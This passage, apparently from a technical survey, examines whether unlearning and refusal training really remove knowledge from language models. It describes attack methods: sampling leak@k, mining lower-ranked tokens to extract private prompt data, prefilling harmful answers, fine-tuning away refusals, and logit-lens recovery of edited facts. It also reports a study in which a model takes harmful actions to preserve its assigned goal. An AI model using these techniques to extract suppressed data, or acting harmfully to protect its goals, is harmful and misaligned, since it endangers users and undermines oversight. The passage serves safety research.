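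### Comparison with the retrained reference

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost no existing method achieves true forgetting, but their retrained reference weakens that conclusion. The table gives the share of TOFU forget questions for which the classifier found a correct answer under greedy decoding, in one sample, and in at least one of 128 samples. Sampling used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retaining as a two-level optimisation problem, and RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method.

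| Model | Greedy | *k* = 1 | *k* = 128 | *k* = 128, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 28.8% | 88.6% | +26.4 points |
| Retrained reference | 8.3% | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 29.5% | 26.1% | 83.5% | +21.3 points |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 74.5% | +12.3 points |
| NPO with the entropy loss | 25.2% | 24.6% | 76.4% | +14.2 points |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 55.2% | −7.0 points |
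| RULE | not reported | 0.1% | 4.1% | −58.1 points |

A model that never saw the facts gives a correct answer to 62.2% of the questions within 128 samples. The original model scores only 26.4 points higher, and NPO removed about half of that difference. Compared with the model that never saw the facts, gradient difference and both NPO versions in the table still retain information, but BLUR-NPO on average does not. Scholten and colleagues' entropy loss did not lower NPO's score in this test, though Reisizadeh and colleagues describe using the loss without the temperature switch.

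Sampling also adds less than it appears to from the raw scores. When the models are compared with a retrained reference, greedy decoding separates them about as well as 128 samples do, on these averages. Under greedy decoding, gradient difference is 21.2 points above the reference and NPO 10.7 points. At *k* = 128, the gaps are 21.3 and 12.3 points. In a single sample, NPO is only 3.7 points above the reference, because the reference's score doubles when it samples instead of decoding greedily.

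Several things could explain the reference's high score. TOFU answers are often guessable, and 128 samples allow many guesses. Classifier errors also add up across samples, so a classifier that wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect replies would report at least one false leak in 128 such replies 72% of the time. On MUSE, the retrained model also produced the supposedly forgotten figure of 11,000 job cuts at Vodafone, perhaps because retained articles covered the same story.

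A single question can be more informative than an average when its answer is hard to guess. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. In the most revealing of 128 samples, NPO gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, while the retrained reference gave Amos Golan. On another question, about the subject of Ji-Yeon Park's books, BLUR-NPO produced the correct answer, leadership, while the reference's most revealing answer was psychology. This suggests BLUR-NPO can leak particular facts even though its average score is below the reference's.

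RULE samples replies from the current model, adds those that the classifier marks as correct to the forget set, and trains against the enlarged set. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated this three times with 20 replies per forget question. The resulting model avoids even answers that a model could guess without having learned them. Its low score of 4.1% may also not hold for new wordings, because they tested it on the training questions, with the same classifier that had selected the training replies. On MUSE, where the training and test questions did not overlap, the gain was smaller, with RULE scoring 0.68 at *k* = 128, compared with 0.79 for the BLUR-NPO model it started from.

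A score so far below the reference suggests over-suppression, but it does not show how low the log-probabilities are. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would score near zero, even if the correct answer's log-probability were an unremarkable −7 nats. When a question has few plausible answers, a user who sees only the text might still suspect the suppressed answer if 128 replies named every obvious candidate except that one.

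A low score can also come from a broken model. On WMDP, the model unlearned with NPO wrote gibberish, so a judge model found no leaks in its free-form answers. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, the unlearned model chose it 94% of the time.

Other studies report how much sampling recovers, but without comparing the results to a retrained model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that unlearned models got wrong under greedy decoding. Sampling recovered the correct answer for an average of 34% of them on news, 15% on Harry Potter and 31% on WMDP. The WMDP figure is hard to interpret because a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time on each new attempt. A newer benchmark, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian,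 Zhang and colleagues, 2026), allowed five samples per question and tested six unlearning methods on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. For questions about a single fact, the recovery rate ranged from 4% to 96%, with NPO between 30% and 49%. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the method and the model, but these rates do not separate retained facts from good guesses.

### Samples against log-probabilities

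A token with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of never appearing in *n* samples. Setting this to one half gives *n* ≈ 0.69/*p*, the number of samples needed for an even chance of seeing the token.

| Answer | Log-probability (nats) | Samples for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo in model A | −1.10 | 2 |
| An answer with a 5% probability | −3.00 | 14 |
| Cairo in model B | −9.50 | about 9,300 |
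| An answer at −28 nats, the highest average among Kaleem's unlearned GPT-2 models | −28 | about 1 trillion |

Sampling therefore works for answers like model A's but is impractical for the strongly suppressed ones in Kaleem's experiment. If the answer ranks among the top *k* tokens, one request for top-*k* logprobs can replace all these samples. A token with probability *p* cannot rank lower than 1/*p*, because every token above it is at least as likely and the total cannot exceed 1. A list of the top 20 tokens therefore includes every token with a probability above 5%. A less likely token's rank depends on how the rest of the probability is spread, so a token with 0.1% might rank fifth or nine-hundredth.

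Neither method shows which candidate is correct. leak@k uses a classifier to identify the correct reply, but a user usually doesn't know which one it is. Someone who asked model A about Voss 64 times would get Paris about 26 times, Cairo 21 times, Rome 10 times and Oslo 6 times, and nothing would mark Cairo as the true answer. A list of log-probabilities has the same problem. A user can pick out the answer only by checking each candidate, as with a password.

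Most answers are also several tokens long, while a list of log-probabilities covers one position. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) point out that a model that has memorised almost every token of a training text can still rank a wrong token first at some positions. Greedy decoding diverges from the text at the first such position. To find the rest, a user has to pick a lower-ranked token there and let the model continue.

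### Private data behind lower-ranked tokens

*Exploiting the Shadows* (Zhou, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) automates this search. Its main target is an assistant that retrieves private documents and places them in its prompt to help answer questions. The attacker, who can see the top-k log-probabilities, asks an ordinary question and adds a request to repeat the earlier text. In the paper's example, the top-ranked token begins an apology, but a continuation from "The", a few ranks lower, repeats the documents. "The" is not itself private, so the attacker has to generate the text that follows it to find out whether it reveals the documents.

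The attack takes the top-k candidates for the first token and generates a short continuation from each. It filters out refusals and repetitions of the question, ranks the remaining continuations by how much they look like copied documents, and completes the top five. Models tend to be more confident when they copy, so a classifier then uses the log-probabilities of each sentence to estimate where the model stops copying and starts writing its own answer. The attack branches again at that point. The classifier was right 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the model.

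Zhou and colleagues inserted invented email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers into the documents and counted an attack as successful only if it recovered a person's details completely. They compared this attack with trying several reworded attack prompts, using a similar total amount of computation. They also tried to extract real phone numbers from training data for 500 people in the Enron email collection, and compared the results with those from greedy decoding.

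| Where the data were | Model | Comparison method | Lower-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 24.2% | 58.3% |
| In the prompt | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.8% | 53.3% |
| In training data, given the preceding text | GPT-J 6B | 10.2% | 15.6% |
| In training data, given the preceding text | Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| In training data, given the preceding text | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.8% | 1.8% |
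| In training data, given only the owner's name | GPT-J 6B | 0.2% | 2.8% |

The large gains are for data in the prompt, where the model has the complete text and only the opening of its reply prevents it from copying. Extracting training data depends on what the weights have memorised, and the correct number is often much further down the list. Success kept rising as Zhou and colleagues increased *k* to 500, a far longer list than the attack on documents needed.

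They had more success with email addresses collected from the web. When they gave a model behind an API the person's name and an affiliation such as an employer, the success rate rose from 1.5% to 36.3%. Work addresses often follow a pattern, so a model could construct many of them without having memorised them. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, and the attack's success rate on them was only 2.2% with the same information.

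These experiments show that private text can rank a few places below a harmless top-ranked reply. This happens much more often when the text is in the prompt than when the model has to recall it. None of the models had gone through unlearning, so the experiments do not measure what unlearning leaves behind.

### When the logits add little to the text

A study of WMDP seems to contradict this. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions about biology. They measured accuracy both from the text of the reply and from the logits, where they counted whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest logit as the answer, regardless of what the model wrote. The two accuracies were closely correlated, and the researchers conclude that logits are not meaningfully more informative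 than text.

The scoring rule accounts for much of this agreement. If a greedy reply is one of the four letters, that letter has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, so it also has the highest of the four. The two measures can differ only when the model writes something else. The model treated with ELM, a method for erasing concepts, replied with a letter 90% of the time, so the measures could differ in few cases. The RMU model did so only 40% of the time, which left more cases where its logits could reveal a hidden answer. Jang and colleagues scored the other 60% of its replies at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Since the two accuracies were still similar, choosing the letter with the highest logit cannot have been much more accurate than guessing in those cases.

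The rule also considers only the top-ranked letter. A correct option that always ranked a close second would count as wrong every time, even though someone looking at the full distribution could notice the pattern. A correct option that always ranked last would push accuracy well below 25%. Accuracy was about 30% for both RMU and ELM, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr model, so neither method consistently made the correct letter rank last.

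Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, generated whole sentences from lower-ranked tokens, and in their most successful tests the answer was in the prompt. A WMDP question also contains the correct option, but the model needs biological knowledge to recognise it. If unlearning has blocked that knowledge, comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters at one position cannot reveal the correct answer.

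The knowledge may still be in the weights. When Jang and colleagues put irrelevant Hindi text before each question, ELM's accuracy rose to 57.3%, and the logits and the text improved together. The other methods showed no comparable recovery. For ELM, changing the prompt revealed more of what the model still knew than either the replies or the four letter logits had on the original questions.

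## What refusal training leaves in the distribution

Unlike unlearning, refusal training can leave a model's knowledge intact and change only how it begins its reply. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave the WMDP questions to two refusal-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with and without the answer options. Without the options, the models sometimes refused, Llama far more often than Qwen. With the options, they almost never refused, and they chose the right letter about as often on the questions they had refused without them as on the rest. In tests by Jang and colleagues, by contrast, unlearning with RMU or ELM reduced accuracy on the biology questions to near chance.

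In 2023, researchers had already found that they could often recover refused content from models that exposed their logits.

Refusal training changes more than the opening words of a response. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Pruning about 0.001% of a model's weights (setting them to zero) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals), and left most other abilities intact. This worked better on safety-trained models than on their predecessors, so the training seems to make harmful answers depend on fewer weights. But the pruned models could still explain why a request was dangerous, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the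 knowledge had survived both the refusal training and the pruning.

### How far into the reply the change reaches

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a 50-token harmful answer has a log-probability of −40 nats, and refusal training lowers the first token's log-probability by 12 nats and changes nothing else. The answer's log-probability falls to −52 nats, which makes it about 160,000 times less likely. But given the first token, the other 49 are as likely as they were before training.

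Real models come fairly close to this extreme. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which had no safety training. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position in an answer, they measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token distributions, given the request and the answer so far. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So partway into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

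The replies fit this pattern. Llama 2 Chat normally refused almost all of the harmful requests, but it produced harmful content for 42.1% of them when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57.0% when they supplied 40. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Both chat models opened about 96% of their replies with a stock refusal phrase, so most of their apparent safety could come from training that made a few such phrases likely.

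Safety training this shallow is also easy to undo. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its next-token probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of the answer. Six steps are too few to teach a model much about dangerous subjects, so the content was probably already in the model.

### Why training stops at the opening

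Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of them begin with a refusal, training rarely reaches the later part of a harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason that applies within the refusal. Training on a refusal pushes up the logit of each of its tokens in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. This is the same factor as in gradient ascent, and it means that a token that is already likely gets only a small push. After "I apologize, but I", even a base model can continue the refusal. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal becomes small at late positions if the base model gives each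 next token there a probability close to 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At that average, the push is still half its maximum, so their mechanism can explain why the signal weakens later in a refusal, but not why it would disappear.

### Training past the opening

To push the change deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The loss for each example is

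−log *p*(refusal | request, first *k* tokens of the harmful answer)

In half of the cases *k* was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in ordinary instructions with its original answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced harmful content under several attacks.

| Attack | Original chat model | After deeper training |
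|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Sampling with varied decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions, and the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break the refusals. The new objective had taught the model to refuse from more starting points without removing the harmful content.

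Some newer methods change probabilities further into the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse again after others had removed their refusals. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and is the method NPO adapts. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a harmful answer by 3.3 nats on average, making each token about 27 times less likely. Presenting the pairs from easy to hard, and updating between stages the model that DPO uses for comparison, increased the drop to 9.0 nats, a factor of about 8,100.

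In this experiment, even standard DPO suppressed tokens beyond the opening of a harmful answer, probably because its training data includes the harmful answer as the rejected response. The deeper suppression also helped against attacks that supply the opening. On Qwen3 8B, their success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. They still succeeded that often even though the tokens deep in a harmful answer had become thousands of times less likely on average.

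In models that reason before they answer, refusal training can change the probabilities well past the first few tokens. In *SAVeR²* (2026), the KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before it decides whether to comply. The divergence between the model's aligned and unaligned versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. But KL divergence reflects every kind of change, including a new style of reasoning, so a high value late in a reply is weaker evidence of suppression than the direct measurement by Kumar and colleagues. Researchers also still test older models, and *SafeSteer* (2026) found the safeguards of Llama 3 8B Instruct concentrated in the first few tokens.

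### The margin between complying and refusing

Because so much depends on the opening, researchers often summarise a model's tendency to comply in a single number, the logit margin:

*d* = *z*(comply) − *z*(refuse)

This margin, *d*, is the same kind that Yin and colleagues measured, but it is between a token that stands for complying and one that stands for refusing. If the model must choose one of the two, it complies with probability σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), or 4.7% when *d* is −3.

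In free text, many words can begin a refusal, so researchers use lists of them. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) adds up the probabilities of typical refusal openings and finds that the sum can differ greatly between harmful and harmless prompts even when a refusal is unlikely in both cases. Such scores predict the actual reply only moderately well:

- In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the log-probability of one common refusal phrase separated refused from answered prompts with an AUROC of 0.764 on Llama 3.2 3B.
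- Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, averaged the margin over the first five tokens and separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.77. Their method needs full logits or the log-probabilities of chosen words, because a top-k list is not enough.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested more directly when the margin predicts behaviour. They combined 14 goals and 18 harms into 252 conflicts, in which Qwen2.5 32B could either take a harmful action to preserve its assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. The model first chose with a single answer token, and the margin between the two answer tokens gave the probability of each choice. The researchers then inserted each answer in turn and asked the model to act by calling one of two tools. It took the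 harmful action 98.1% of the time after the harmful answer and 3.4% of the time after the refusal. Together these give

P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × σ(*d* / *T*)

where the temperature *T* was 0.7. The formula fitted the sampled actions closely, but the test was an easy one. The second step mostly repeated the first, and in 197 of the 252 conflicts the model's choice was close to certain. The formula also has a floor. With a margin of −10, the model almost never chooses harm, yet the predicted rate is still 3.4%, because all of it comes from cases where the model chose refusal and then acted harmfully anyway. For rare actions, the margin says little about the rate.

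The link weakened further when the researchers placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios. The new margin was roughly −7.53 + 1.10*d*, so a conflict with *d* = 5 in the short prompt would drop to about −2 and switch from harm to refusal. The ranking of the conflicts was only partly preserved, with a correlation of 0.69. The way the model had to respond also affected the results.

| Setting | Harmful actions |
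|---|---|
| One answer token, computed from the logits | 37.5% |
| A sentence of free text | 47.8% |
| A tool call | 73.8% |
| A simulated mailbox, with the harmful action spelled out | 45.3% |
| The same mailbox, where the model must infer the action | 25.4% |
| The same mailbox, where it must also find the facts | 2.8% |

In 84% of runs, the agent neither took the harmful action nor refused, so the low 2.8% rate of harm is not mainly due to refusal. About one in six of the remaining runs was harmful. An agent that was better at searching the mailbox might therefore cause harm more often.

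All of these results come from one model. Reading margins from answer letters is also a problem, because Epifantsev and colleagues found that the instruction to answer with a letter itself suppresses refusal. On questions that Llama refused most of the time in open-ended form but answered correctly when given options, its usual refusal opening had a probability below 1% where it had to give a letter. Jaipersaud and Creager reduced this problem by making refusal one of the two options, but a model may still answer differently in its own words. Changing the margin also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour, so *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports the two separately.

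### Forecasting from small probabilities

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests before release, while users will send it billions. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Developers can't tell from a clean test run whether the risk is one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, so they want to know the probability itself.

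Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a sampled reply to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest values. The researchers therefore forecast how high the maximum will be among *n* queries, using a much smaller test set. They convert each probability *p* to a score:

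ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with log *n*, where *n* is the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger *n*. Along this line, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −log *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2 nats, a factor of two thirds. The same factor gives 6.1 nats, or a probability of 0.2%, for 10,000 queries, and 4.1 nats, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

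They tested this on Claude models with 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the maximum for up to 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method gave false reassurance by underestimating the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

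These forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries, and an attacker who adapts to the model would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning signal. They also used forecasts to decide which of two models should generate test attacks. They picked the better one 63% of the time, and 79% when the choice made a difference of more than two orders of magnitude.

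For most of the tests, the elicitation probability was the probability of one fixed harmful text. A developer can compute this in a single pass by adding up log-probabilities, even if its public API no longer provides them. But this probability excludes every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole replies and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

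Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful reply with far fewer samples. They alter the model's activations to make it more compliant, sample replies *x* from this altered model, and correct for the alteration:

estimate = average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the reply's probabilities under the original and altered models. A harmful reply that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a reply. The method requires access to the weights, but with 500 samples it can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time.

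Harmful replies of this kind are common in refusal-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding, but it gave at least one in 10,000 samples to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Classifier errors add up across samples here too, but Olmo's 17.9% suggests that such errors are rare, at least on its replies.

A request's wording can matter more than its content. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to trick the target model, the estimated probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. A low probability for one phrasing is poor evidence that a model will refuse the same request in different words.

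*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of estimate to events as rare as one in a billion by training the altered model instead of steering it. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value. The test used events whose probability could be verified independently, such as the appearance of a particular token, so the method's accuracy for equally rare harmful answers is still unknown.

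## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

Most of the measurements so far have used the model's final output. In the Voss example, subtracting 6 from Cairo's logit made a model that knew the fact look exactly like one that had never learned it. Someone with the weights can also examine the model's intermediate states and check whether Cairo appears in them.

### From a hidden state to a token distribution

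A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to the numbers in it. After the last layer, the model computes its logits from the list.

The logit lens applies that final computation early. If *h*⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream after layer *l* and *W* is the output matrix, the lens gives the distribution

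*p*⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*⁽ˡ⁾))

where norm is the rescaling that the model always applies before the output matrix. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's ordinary output. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 in a post on the forum LessWrong. It requires no training, but it does require the weights, or at least the hidden states and the output matrix. An API's log-probabilities are no substitute because they describe only the last layer.

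Readings from early layers can be misleading. Training fits only the last layer's state to the output matrix, so an early layer may store "Cairo" in a form that later layers have to convert. The lens then gives "Cairo" a low probability even though the layer contains the information. Another token may score high only because its row in the output matrix resembles the early state.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects for this by transforming the state first:

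*p*⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(*W* · norm(*A*ₗ*h*⁽ˡ⁾ + *b*ₗ))

Each layer has its own matrix *A*ₗ and vector *b*ₗ, which researchers train so that the reading matches the model's final output. Matching that output is awkward for work on unlearning, because a tuned lens trained on an unlearned model's answers about Voss would learn to predict Paris. Its training text should therefore be unrelated to the forget set.

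### One answer over six layers

Suppose that model B has six layers, and that the lens gives these invented readings for "Mira Voss was born in the city of".

| Layer | Cairo | Paris | Top token | Cairo in the model that never learned the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 18% | "the" | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | Paris | 13% |
| 3 | 46% | 24% | Cairo | 11% |
| 4 | 71% | 14% | Cairo | 10% |
| 5 | 12% | 51% | Paris | 8% |
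| 6 (output) | 0.0075% | 60.7% | Paris | 7.6% |

Cairo is the top token at layers 3 and 4, falls behind Paris at layer 5, and has almost no probability at the output. Listing the top token at each of layers 3 to 5 gives both Cairo and Paris. Searching for the token that loses the most probability between neighbouring layers gives only Cairo, which falls by 59 percentage points after layer 4. In log-probability, Cairo falls more after layer 5 (7.4 nats) than after layer 4 (1.8 nats), so which layer seems to suppress it depends on the scale.

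The last column shows, for comparison, a model with no information about Voss. Cairo's 71% at layer 4 is evidence that the model being tested has some, but the 15% at layer 1 is not, because the comparison model has nearly the same reading there.

### Facts that researchers tried to delete

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, turned both ways of reading such a table into attacks. They studied model editing, which changes a single fact by rewriting a few weight matrices. The editing method ROME changes one layer, and MEMIT changes several. The facts came from CounterFact and zsRE, and all had one-token answers that the model, GPT-J, had known before the edit.

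An attack succeeded if the deleted answer was among *B* candidates. Patil and colleagues justify this with three situations. An attacker may be able to test several candidates, as with a password. An attacker may also act on all of them at once, such as by harassing someone at several possible email addresses. Finally, a person who asked for the deletion would not be satisfied if a short list of candidates still contained their home or work address.

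The first attack collects the *k* most likely tokens from each layer in a chosen set *L*, so the budget *B* is *k* × |*L*|. Four tokens from each of five layers make a budget of 20. The second attack collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next. A third needs no access to the weights and samples answers to rephrased questions. The table gives success rates at *B* = 20 for CounterFact facts edited with ROME, grouped by what the edit trained the model to do.

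| Training objective | Top tokens per layer | Rising or falling tokens | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Make the answer less likely | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Give a particular false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Keep the answer out of the top *k* at chosen layers | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Flatten the lens distribution at chosen layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
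| Make the answer less likely for rephrasings too | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% |

With "dummy" as the target, even a single candidate was right 18% of the time. MEMIT generally leaked more than ROME, and on zsRE the top tokens contained the answer in 89% of cases. Training the model to give a false answer probably did so badly on CounterFact because it ranks one wrong token first and can leave the true one just below it.

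Both defences aimed at the lens worked against the attack they were built for, but keeping the answer out of the top *k* gave much weaker protection against the attack that tracks rises and falls. Flattening the distributions stopped both attacks on ROME edits, but the attacks still succeeded 34% and 39% of the time on MEMIT edits. Neither defence helped against rephrasing. After flattening, a user who saw only text recovered 28% of the facts by rephrasing, far more than someone using the lens. Adding rephrasings to the training helped only if the attacker used exactly the same ones.

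These rates are hard to interpret without comparing them to those of a model that never learned the facts. Twenty candidates is a lenient cutoff when the answer is a country, and it would have covered all 12 cities in Kaleem's test. A lens hit is evidence that the model still computes the answer on that prompt only if it is stronger than the hit from a reference model retrained without the facts. In Kaleem's calibration of the lens, NPO models scored below the reference and RMU models scored above it. Even a hit that passes this comparison does not establish that a user could get the model to write the answer.

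The result also depends on the prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied edited models that gave the new answer to a plain question but returned to the old one when the prompt mentioned it first. For example, a model edited to name a new US president might revert after the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" On such prompts, they applied the lens to the inputs and outputs of individual parts of the network. Some later-layer attention modules, which bring in information from other positions in the text, raised the old answer's probability, while the feed-forward modules, which process each position separately, lowered it. Applying the lens only to the plain question could therefore miss an answer that the network builds when the text triggers it.

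### When the lens shows nothing

Methods that alter hidden states directly tend to do well in lens tests. *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that pushes the hidden states of forget-set text away from their usual main directions at a single layer. On the model Yi-6B-Chat, it reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.4% to 27.7%, where guessing gives 25%. Lens readings of the attention and feed-forward modules stayed near the unlearned model's accuracy, and prompts optimised over 2,000 steps reached only 28.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the method fundamentally changes the model's internal representations, but the knowledge could still be there in a different form, because neither test changes the weights or fits a new readout to the altered states.

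*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that gap can be by comparing two variants of the idea behind RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr 7B. Representational addition adds a fixed vector to the hidden states of forget-set text. Representational ablation subtracts a multiple of each state's component along that vector. The vector can be random or represent a concept such as truthfulness. The researchers took the lens's probabilities for the letters A to D as the model's answer to each question.

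Under addition, lens accuracy stayed low at every layer, but under ablation the lens recovered some of the knowledge from the middle layers. Dang and colleagues then attacked the same models in other ways. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions. The original model scored 63.9% on them.

| Unlearning variant | No attack | Lens, last layer | After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set texts | After removing the "unlearning direction" |
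|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, random vector | 26.8% | 26.8% | 59.0% | 62.8% |
| Addition, truthfulness vector | 29.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 62.8% |
| Ablation, truthfulness vector | 39.8% | 30.2% | 63.8% | 54.4% |

The last-layer lens could hardly have revealed much, since it reads the same state that produces the ordinary output. The more informative result is that addition with a random vector passed the lens test at all layers, and then five texts restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Five texts cannot teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge was still in the weights. (Relearning can be slower in a fresh model distilled from the unlearned one.)

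With the truthfulness vector, relearning from five texts also failed, but two other attacks restored the knowledge. Accuracy returned to 62.8% when the researchers removed the direction of the average difference between the unlearned and original models' hidden states. This attack requires a copy of the original model. Accuracy reached 56.1% when they instead pruned weights that strongly affected the forget set but not the retained text.

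When the logit lens fails to recover an answer, this shows only that the output matrix does not turn the states into that answer at the layers and on the prompts tested. The states may still contain the information, and even if they don't, the weights may.

### Decoders trained on hidden states

One way around this limit is to replace the fixed output matrix with one trained for the purpose. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) begin by arguing that the output matrix can miss information in the hidden state. Suppose that moving the hidden state along some direction *v* adds almost the same number to every logit, which hardly changes the probabilities. A model could then store the difference between Cairo and Rome along *v*, and neither the output nor the lens, which uses the same matrix, would show it. A trained decoder could give weight to that direction and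 recover the answer.

Their theorem makes this quantitative. Let ε be the most that a unit step along *v* changes any logit, apart from a shift common to all of them. Let μ be the average position along *v* for a given piece of content, and let τ² be the variance of random noise around it. Under the theorem's assumptions about the noise,

information about the content in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

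information about the content in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

N(μ) measures how spread out μ is and equals its variance if μ follows a normal distribution. If μ is normal with a variance of 4, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the output carries at most 0.0004 nats of information about the content, while the hidden state carries at least 0.8 nats.

The theorem shows that a model can hide information this way, but not that unlearned models do. Its lower bound also requires content that varies continuously. For a fact with a fixed list of possible answers, such as 12 cities, N(μ) is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, although the geometric argument still holds.

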